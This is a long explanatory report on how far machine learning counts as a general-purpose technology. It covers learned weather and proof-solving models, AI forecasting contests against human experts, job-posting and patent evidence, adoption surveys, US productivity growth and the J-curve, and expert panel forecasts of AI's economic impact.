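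ECMWF then built its own learned model and began running it daily in February 2025, alongside the physics-based one. It reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami made a preliminary comparison of forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season and found that a DeepMind model's five-day track errors were less than half those of the main American physics-based model. The US weather service introduced its own learned model in December 2025. It uses 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs, but the service reported that the first version predicted hurricane strength less accurately.

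Extreme weather remains a weakness of learned models. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed every strong cyclone (category 3 to 5) from a model's training data and then tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. But when the training data included strong storms from one ocean, the model could forecast strong storms in another. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading learned models. A learned model can therefore be more accurate on most days but less accurate on the few when forecasts matter most, and climate change will make records more common.

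Learned weather models also depend on physics-based ones. Meteorologists used a physics-based model to fill the gaps in those 39 years of records, and the learned models mostly still rely on one to estimate the current weather.

### From the next word to a proof

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that machine learning only improves jobs that already consisted of prediction. Kuhn's objection was roughly the same, that there were many past cases but the improvements were small. Language models are the main reason to doubt it.

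A language model is trained on a very large collection of text. At each point, it gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word), and the computer adjusts the model's numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. Schoenegger and Park (2023) note in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* that models trained on this simple task appear proficient at translation, coding and bar exams.

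The next word often depends on things that are hard to work out. Predicting what follows "The capital of Australia is" requires a fact. Predicting what follows "4,817 + 2,968 =" requires addition, because there are too many sums for the model to memorise them all. Keeping track of what each variable contains helps the model predict the next line of a computer program. These abilities reduce the model's errors across a huge number of texts, so training tends to produce them.

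A model that predicts the next word can also write, by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. This mostly produces the kind of text people would have written, including their mistakes, so companies add a second stage of training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a program or a proof, the computer tests them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

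The second stage depends on the first. If a model gets one proof in 50 right, a thousand attempts give it about 20 correct proofs to learn from. A model that produced random symbols would get none right, so training would have nothing to reinforce. In this stage the model learns what works rather than predicting what people would write, but this is still machine learning. It also reduces the dependence on past cases that Kuhn complained about, because the model generates new ones.

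First Proof, a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems. Its *Third Batch* (2026) used ten problems that human mathematicians had solved but not published, so the answers couldn't be in any training data. About 30 experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36, and that ProofCouncil, which an academic team built from several companies' models, got nine right for $1,888. In June, the best system had solved six or seven of an earlier set of ten, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). A system built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3 got none right in October, so not all good language models have this ability yet.

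The reviewers also thought the writing was generally weak, and only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. People chose the problems and knew that each had a proof of 12 pages or less. First Proof doesn't test the ability to find a question worth asking, which is a large part of research.

Even so, these are more than small improvements to an existing prediction job. "It only predicts the next word" describes the first training task, but a system's abilities depend on what it had to learn to do that task well. Being trained to predict therefore doesn't generally mean that a system is only an incremental advance. It could still mean that in some fields, especially where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right.

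### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and company decisions should be hard for learned models to predict, because they have few close precedents and the people involved react to each other. They also make an unusually clean test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are published. Some papers have tested models on questions that were already settled, and claimed that the models matched the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises against trusting these results, because the models may have read the answers.

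Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the Moon, GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the median of the human forecasters (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. GPT-4's improvement on that score was small enough to be luck, although 23 questions are too few to rule out a little skill.

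After that, Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the top forecasters, but the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one or two years was much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports both estimates.

The best evidence is a series of contests in which Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with ten of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their forecasting records. Both teams answer the same questions (99 in spring 2026), and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros on average, for example 57% where the Pros gave 70%.

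| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then closed most of their gap with the Pros between mid-2025 and early 2026. Wilson (2026) stresses in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' remaining lead that summer is far too small to distinguish from luck. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, which now looks reasonable.

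An AI won a different contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent a couple of thousand dollars and less than 150 hours on it. The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because anyone can enter and the best human forecasters might not take part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that makes forecasting bots, likens such results to exhibition matches.

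Trading profits are even weaker evidence of forecasting skill. The Hindustan Times mentions a bot developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, one of the best returns in that market's history. Among thousands of traders, someone will do spectacularly well by chance, and we hear much less about the bots that lost money.

ForecastBench, a continuous test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed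 41% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions asked since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

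Another problem affects the half of the test that comes from prediction markets. Forecasters see the current market price on these questions, so a very simple baseline is to copy it. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, clearly beat it after adjustment for the number of forecasters tested. On these questions, parity between the two may mostly mean that both stayed close to a market price that was already good.

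The bots' main advantage seems to be how much they can read. For one Metaculus question, a bot read Amharic election results from the Ethiopian electoral board, and Telling the Future estimates that a bot can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. Forecasts have also become cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Demand will probably rise, as it did for the lender's $5 forecast.

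Some of the most useful questions are still difficult for AI forecasters or untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a government changed its policing budget, when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. The Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead. Capable AI forecasters haven't been available long enough for anyone to test them over several years, let alone use them with confidence on a question about 2100.

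It is also unclear how much better forecasting could get. In a 2010 study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings, which may mean that little more was predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams even, so sport is a poor guide to other fields, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. If the best human forecasts are already near the limit, AI forecasts of world events will be cheap and good but not much better than what a rich organisation could already buy.

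### Which problems suit learned prediction

| Problem | Past cases | Are the important inputs in the data? | Do old patterns still hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 170,000 structures | Mostly | Yes | Far ahead of older methods |
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | 39 years of global records | Mostly | Usually, except for records | Ahead of physics on most measures |
| Set problems in mathematics | Vast text, plus attempts a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Up to nine in ten solved |
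| World events within months | Few close precedents, but a lot of news | Partly | Often not | About level with the best people |
| Flu from searches | 1,152 data points | Indirectly | No | Worse than old official data |
| A child's life at 15 | 4,242 families | Many are missing | Partly | Barely ahead of a simple regression |

The middle columns predict the last one fairly well but don't fully explain it. Narayanan and Salganik suggest that inferring a cause from its effect, such as identifying a species from a photograph, is easier than predicting a future event, because noise builds up over time. Weather forecasting involves predicting the future of a chaotic system, yet learned models outperform physics-based ones. Chaos limits physics-based models just as much, so it affects how accurate the best forecast can be more than which method produces it.

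How much learned prediction helps also depends on the method it is compared with. Formulas predict human behaviour better than clinicians do, even though behaviour is hard to predict, because clinicians are inconsistent. The Fragile Families teams were compared with a regression, which is consistent and already used the most informative facts, and their extra variables added very little. Learned prediction therefore has most to offer where the existing method is an inconsistent person or a calculation that needs a lot of computing power, and least where a simple formula already works.

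Fast checking may matter most over a century, because it alone among the properties in the table lets a system overcome a shortage of records. A model can attempt a million proofs in the time a child takes to grow up. Researchers can extend this to other fields by building cheap, trustworthy tests, such as automated laboratories for new materials. They can't do so for questions like whether a family will face eviction in six years, because the only test is to wait, and by then rents, laws and landlords will have changed.

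## Adoption, patents and productivity so far

Clinics left accurate formulas mostly unused for decades, so a forecast of machine learning's importance should also rest on evidence that firms use it, inventors build on it and the economy produces more per hour worked. There is now fairly good evidence for the first two, although the figures depend a lot on how researchers define AI. Machine learning's effect on national output is still hard to separate from other changes since 2020.

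### Job postings

Patents are a slow way to spot a general-purpose technology, because a patent office takes about three years to grant one and citations from later patents take about a decade to build up. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022; journal version 2023) uses job advertisements instead, because firms usually have to hire people before they can do much with a new technology.

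They used 202 million American online postings from January 2010 to October 2019. For candidates, they took the technologies that the consultancy Gartner had put on its "hype cycle" lists since 1995, and kept the 21 that also appeared in the postings as skills. They then found a measure for each mark of a general-purpose technology:

- For wide use, they calculated how evenly demand for the skill was spread across industries. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every industry wants the skill equally and 1 if only one industry wants it.
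- For continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that asked for the skill, and worked out what share of its postings were research jobs.
- For further inventions, they calculated the Gini coefficient again for research jobs alone.

The table gives the 2019 results for some of the technologies. Lower Gini coefficients are better.

| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share | Gini, research jobs |
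|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| 3D printing | 0.75 | 1,569 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| Blockchain | 0.77 | 524 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.90 | 441 | 40.8% | 0.94 |

In the main ranking, machine learning was the only technology in the top five on all four measures. It came first for the number of research jobs and for their spread across industries.

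Gartner's candidates are better evidence than a list of past successes, because Gartner chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. Several look like disappointments. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar put nanotechnology on their 2005 list as a forecast, but it appeared in 1,143 postings in 2010 and only 1,081 in 2019.

But in 2010 the method would not have identified machine learning as a general-purpose technology. Only 7,255 job postings mentioned it that year, mostly in a few industries, and telecommunications was the only technology that looked general-purpose. Two years later, a deep learning system won an image-labelling contest, and that win started the present boom. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how important a technology will be over the rest of the century. Quantum computing, which scored badly in 2019, could still become important as machine learning did.

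The scores also only rank technologies, and nobody knows how high a technology has to score to count as general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that a research job that lists machine learning as a skill may involve using it without improving it. Firms may also list a fashionable skill that the job hardly needs.

Machine learning's first place depends partly on how they grouped the technologies. Data science had more research jobs (26,527), but they left it out of the main ranking because it overlaps so much with machine learning. They conclude that the likely general-purpose technology is the whole cluster, which also includes big data and data mining. That seems right, since the same work has gone by all of these names.

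Demand for AI skills has kept growing since their data ended. Baily and colleagues report that AI skills appeared in 31% of American job postings in the information sector in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7%.

### Patents

Cockburn and colleagues found little sign in patents up to 2014 that learning systems were spreading beyond computing. Studies with later data are more favourable. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) concludes that generative AI appears to have all three marks of such a technology, although any large productivity gains may take time.

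PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports that between 2000 and 2023, inventors filed 32,780 generative AI patents for software, 5,994 for life and medical sciences, and 1,420 for banking and finance. It also reports that more than 80% of generative AI patents were cited within three years, and that later patents in 34 technical fields cited those published in 2018.

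An earlier OECD study, *What technologies are at the core of AI?*, compared "core" AI patents with other American patents from 2000 to 2018 and found the core patents more original and more general. However, the study chose its core patents because many other AI patents cited them. A patent with a hundred citations has far more chances to be cited in an unexpected field than a patent with two, so some of this difference may come from how the study chose its sample.

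A more basic problem is deciding which patents are about AI. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four definitions of AI to American patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | Patents it finds | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as terms for neural networks | 54,000 | Speeding up |
| World Intellectual Property Organization's classification | 159,000 | Speeding up |
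| Citations of scientific work on AI | 178,000 | Slowing down |
| US patent office's method, which includes inventions that merely use AI | 595,000 | Slowing down |

Together, the four definitions cover 732,000 patents, but only 1.37% of these, or about 10,000, meet all four. Hötte and colleagues find that AI looks like a general-purpose technology under each definition, but whether AI invention appears to have sped up or slowed down in the 2010s depends on which one is used.

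The US patent office's definition also shows that a set of patents can easily look broad just because it is large. Its patents cover 70% to 90% of all technical classes, more than any other set, but a set that large would cover many classes anyway. Its average patent belongs to fewer classes than the average patent in any other set.

All of this evidence ends in 2019, before chatbots. The index of American AI patents that Baily and colleagues use covers later years. It began climbing in 2018, soon reached a level about 50% higher, and has stayed there since 2019. They interpret this as a surge in research on generative AI, and patents in language, vision and speech did rise further. The plateau shows that the surge lasted, but it isn't evidence that AI invention is still accelerating.

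Baily and colleagues also looked for signs that firms use AI in their own research. They searched records of company conference calls for AI terms within ten words of "research", "discover" or words that begin like "invention". After a sudden jump, about 60 public companies a quarter have used such phrases since 2023. That is a small share of the thousands of companies listed in the United States, and companies can talk to investors about AI research without doing much of it.

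### Better value or just more spending

A technology that improves only because people spend more on it doesn't raise productivity. Baily and colleagues therefore distinguish higher test scores from more ability for the same cost. Early language models improved largely by getting bigger, from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. PPC Land cites the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training computation since 2010 as evidence that generative AI keeps improving, but computation is an input, so its growth doesn't show that models deliver more for the same cost.

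The evidence on value is also good. A $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20. More efficient algorithms have also cut the cost of training. Of the three marks, continuing improvement probably has the strongest support.

### How many firms and workers use it

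The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes grew from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17% or 18%.

Most of that jump came from the change in wording. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series therefore makes adoption appear to nearly double within weeks. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

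Other surveys give very different figures. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in November 2025 that 88% of firms were using AI. The pollsters Gallup and Pew surveyed workers.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | American firms of all sizes | about 17% |
| McKinsey, November 2025 | Mostly large corporations | 88% |
| Gallup, end of 2025 | American workers, any use at work | 50% |
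| Gallup, end of 2025 | American workers, daily use | 13% |
| Pew, September 2025 | American workers, for at least some of their work | 21% |

Baily and colleagues think the gap between the Census Bureau's and McKinsey's adoption figures comes mostly from firm size. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and one factory with 455. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of the town's workers work for a firm that does. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what matters for national output.

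Europe seems to be following a similar path. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reported that among firms with at least ten workers, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

Individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its first model. The difference is much smaller at work, where about 28% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% who used a computer on the job three years after the IBM launch.

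The comparison somewhat favors AI, because IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500, while a chatbot is free to try on a phone that people already own. Many people therefore count as users even though they hardly use it. By August 2025, more than half of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but the same economists estimated that workers spent only about 6% of their work hours using it.

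Use is also concentrated in certain jobs. When researchers at Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with Claude by occupation, programmers and scientists accounted for a far larger share of the conversations than of employment. Baily and colleagues calculate from these data that 87.6% of American employment is in occupational groups that use Claude about in proportion to their size or less. The data come from one company, whose product is popular with programmers, so they probably overstate the concentration.

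The weakest version of the importance forecast is that most firms and adults in most lines of work will rely on machine learning. Adoption is on course to reach that level but has not yet done so, since only one worker in eight uses machine learning daily.

### From faster tasks to more output

The experiments behind the growth estimates mostly timed people on a single task. In one, 95 programmers had to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. In customer service, the average productivity gain was 14%, but new and less skilled staff gained about a third and the most experienced gained almost nothing.

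Gains tend to be smaller in ordinary work than in set exercises. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2024) ran trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. In METR's trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them 20% faster. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but the result was unreliable because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI.

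A productivity gain in one task can lead to a smaller gain in final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software from coding to use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity in their study by as much as 180%, but software releases rose only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

The bottlenecks in growth models could explain the gap between code and releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The other 64%, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it, takes as long as before. A release then needs 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team could produce only 56% more releases unless the other work also sped up.

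The missing downloads may have a different cause. People have only so much time to try new software, so extra releases may compete for the same users. Or the extra programs may be less useful, because the best ideas were worth building even when coding was slow. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. A company that writes a program for its own warehouse may save a lot of money without anybody downloading it.

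In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. In an earlier survey about generative AI alone, which Baily and colleagues quote, more than 80% saw no tangible effect on company-wide profit, although many reported savings in particular departments.

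A flat share is disappointing, but real gains can fail to appear in profits. If every lender buys the same $5 forecast, competition should push interest rates down until most of the benefit goes to borrowers. Lenders could then truthfully report no extra profit, even though the economy was better off. The share also can't show whether the effect has grown at firms that already had one.

Data on wages and working hours avoid some of these problems. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed jobs, such as accounting and teaching, to official pay records. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on users' earnings or recorded hours. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, so they are a better guide to how early chatbots affected work than to what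 current systems can do.

### American productivity growth

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster lately. In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that it had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He argued that AI's effect was finally becoming visible. Official figures later showed growth of a little over 2% for 2025, after the economy grew less at the end of the year than forecasters had expected. That is still faster than in the 2010s but well below the late 1990s, when computers lifted growth to around 3%.

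The cause of the productivity growth is hard to establish. Productivity is output per hour worked, so counting fewer hours for the same output raises it, whether or not anyone used AI. Brynjolfsson's estimate was high partly because the government had revised its count of jobs sharply downward. Productivity also fell in 2022 after jumping during the pandemic, so some later growth may be a return to normal. Spending on data centres and other equipment may account for some of it too.

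The time AI saves workers puts a rough limit on its contribution to productivity. In a survey in late 2024, Bick and his co-authors found that American workers' own estimates implied that generative AI was saving 1.4% of all working hours. If every saved hour had gone into equally useful work, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4% over the two years since ChatGPT's release, or 0.7 percentage points a year. The true figure was probably lower, because people overestimate the time they save and spend some of it on breaks. AI could still explain a noticeable part of the recent improvement in productivity, especially as its use has grown since the survey.

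Baily and colleagues note that older machine learning, in systems such as search engines and online shops, already contributed to growth in the 2010s. If that contribution is fading, generative AI has to replace it before total growth can rise. Machine learning as a whole could therefore be adding more to growth each year than the change in the growth rate, but nobody has measured how much of the earlier growth trend came from it.

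### The J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue that a new general-purpose technology makes firms invest heavily in things statisticians mostly don't count, such as training, redesigned jobs and new ways of working. As a result, measured productivity understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, so it can dip before it recovers even if AI is working.

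A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them rebuild the firm's procedures around AI instead of making goods. The new procedures are worth the $2 million of output the firm gives up, and from the third year they raise annual sales to $11 million.

| | Goods sold | Value of new procedures created | True output | Measured output per worker |
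|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | none | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million | $1 million a year | $10 million | $90,000 |
| Year 3 onward | $11 million | none | $11 million | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the workers produce as much value as before. In the third year it rises by 22%, although true output rises by only 10%. Part of that 10% is a return on the $2 million investment. If a fair return is 10% a year, or $200,000, the gain in total factor productivity is 8%. Statisticians who don't know about the investment will credit all of it to technical progress.

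If the project fails and the new procedures are worthless, the first two years still look exactly the same in the statistics, so no one can tell from early productivity figures whether the investment was good.

One way to test the J-curve against other evidence is to check whether the hidden investment is big enough. Measured growth falls short of true growth only while the uncounted investment is rising as a share of output. To hide one percentage point of growth in an economy of $30 trillion, American firms would have to spend $300 billion more on it each year than the year before. After five years, they would be spending an extra $1.5 trillion a year. Data centres don't count towards this, because statisticians already record them as investment. Spending on that scale should be visible in what firms pay for training, consultants and staff on internal projects. A large hidden boom from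 AI is therefore possible for a few years, but hard to believe over decades.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from share prices. If each extra dollar of computers at a firm goes with far more than an extra dollar of stock market value, the difference may be the value of the training and procedures that accompany the computers. Counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher in 2017 than official figures showed. But the method works badly in a bubble, because it would count investors' excitement about AI as useful new procedures.

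Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) tested the J-curve more directly, using census data on individual American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that adopting AI reduced productivity and profit at first, but early adopters later grew faster. This fits the J-curve, but the later growth was found only among firms that survived. If AI projects contributed to some of the other firms' failures, the survivors' recovery overstates what a typical adopter should expect.

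The J-curve reasonably explains why gains might be late, but it isn't evidence that they are coming. Any upturn should appear first in firms that adopted machine learning early and had little to reorganise, such as software companies. If those firms still show no gain by the early 2030s, the J-curve will be a much less convincing explanation for the delay.

### Gordon and Brynjolfsson's bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s, an outcome Metaculus members gave a 48% chance. The two made the bet through Long Bets, a website where the stakes go to charity.

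In mid-2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 1.8% a year, almost exactly the threshold in Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon. Fast growth in the second half of 2025 then moved Brynjolfsson slightly ahead. If growth averaged about 1.9% a year over the first six years, he needs about 1.65% a year over the last four to win. But growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and a return to that rate would lower the decade's average to 1.74%, so Gordon would win.

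With a margin that small, a routine revision to the number of hours people worked could decide the winner.

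## What expert panels and surveys expect

American productivity figures are still too close to the old trend to show how much machine learning will matter, so researchers have also asked informed people to forecast its effects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its experts almost the same question as the importance forecast, but about "AI" rather than machine learning, and only up to 2040. They think AI will probably be at least a technology of the century by then. So far they have greatly underestimated AI's test scores, but they haven't necessarily underestimated its effect on society.

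### The panel's answers

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and surveys the panel's members every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, a mix of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

Panel members forecast how AI's impact in 2040 will compare with that of past technologies by dividing 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter scale. In summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to be a technology of the century (level 8). On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least that level, compared with 43% from the public. Experts gave a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, like the printing press, and the public gave 22%.

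The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, in the panel's eighth survey. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| Group | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 70% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 65.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the superforecasters' most common choice. But about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% went down by more than one level.

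These averages are not very sensitive to the most extreme outcomes. But if each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 11% for level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the average impact they expect. That average impact therefore depends mostly on the 11%, which is also the number experts have least evidence for. The importance forecast requires only level 8, so it would still hold if the 11% were far too high.

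The panel's probability for the whole century should be above 70%, because some technologies take longer than 15 years to have their full effect. If machine learning took as long as electricity did, its effect on productivity would peak in about 2052. A panel member who expects this timing could reasonably choose level 7 for 2040 and still believe the importance forecast.

Most of the 70% also doesn't depend on machines matching humans. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI does arrive, the experts give a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, so the overall chance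 by then is about 20%. At least 50 of the 70 percentage points must therefore come from futures in which AI reaches level 8 without AGI.

### A forecast of votes

The average expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues thinks that 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario in December 2030 when picking which of three scenarios best matches the world. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The first release of the results misreported the 23% as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

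The two statements can be very different. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one. A second expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every member chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will. Both experts answer 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Similarly, a candidate whom election forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

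The same correction applies to the 28% that the first release gave for the slow scenario. It doesn't affect the Richter answers, because members gave those as probabilities.

### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of the American economy from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Economic growth is easier to measure than a Richter level, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Some of the difference may not be due to AI, but the half-point gap with the medium-run forecasts is close to the OECD's task-accounting estimate.

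The 69 economists reached this modest figure despite expecting substantial advances in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they gave a 47% chance that a "moderate" scenario would fit 2030 best, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs laboratories with little supervision. They gave 14% to a rapid scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even after rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. US growth last averaged more than that over a decade in 1992–2001. Sustained growth of 3.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would.

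In their written reasons, economists mentioned the decades electricity and computers took to raise productivity, work that still needs people, an ageing population, and the time needed to build power stations. Some thought a very rapid scenario could reduce growth, through war or because many people stopped working.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights the finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the economists' forecasts. The growth forecasts suggest why this share is so low. They average 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which has a 14% chance, so they must average about 2.3% in the other scenarios. The rapid scenario therefore adds little more than one percentage point to expected growth, but the economists' 80% range for growth within that scenario runs from 1% to 7%.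 They disagree mostly about how very capable AI would affect an economy, and better AI test results can't settle that.

LEAP's experts expect faster growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in summer 2026 their median forecast for the advanced economies after rapid AI progress was 5% growth in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because LEAP's panel includes many people who aren't economists and its question covered more countries. Both are well below the explosive growth that some models allow.

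### How much the wording matters

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. They expected AI to be able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028, and to write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician, giving each at least a 50% chance.

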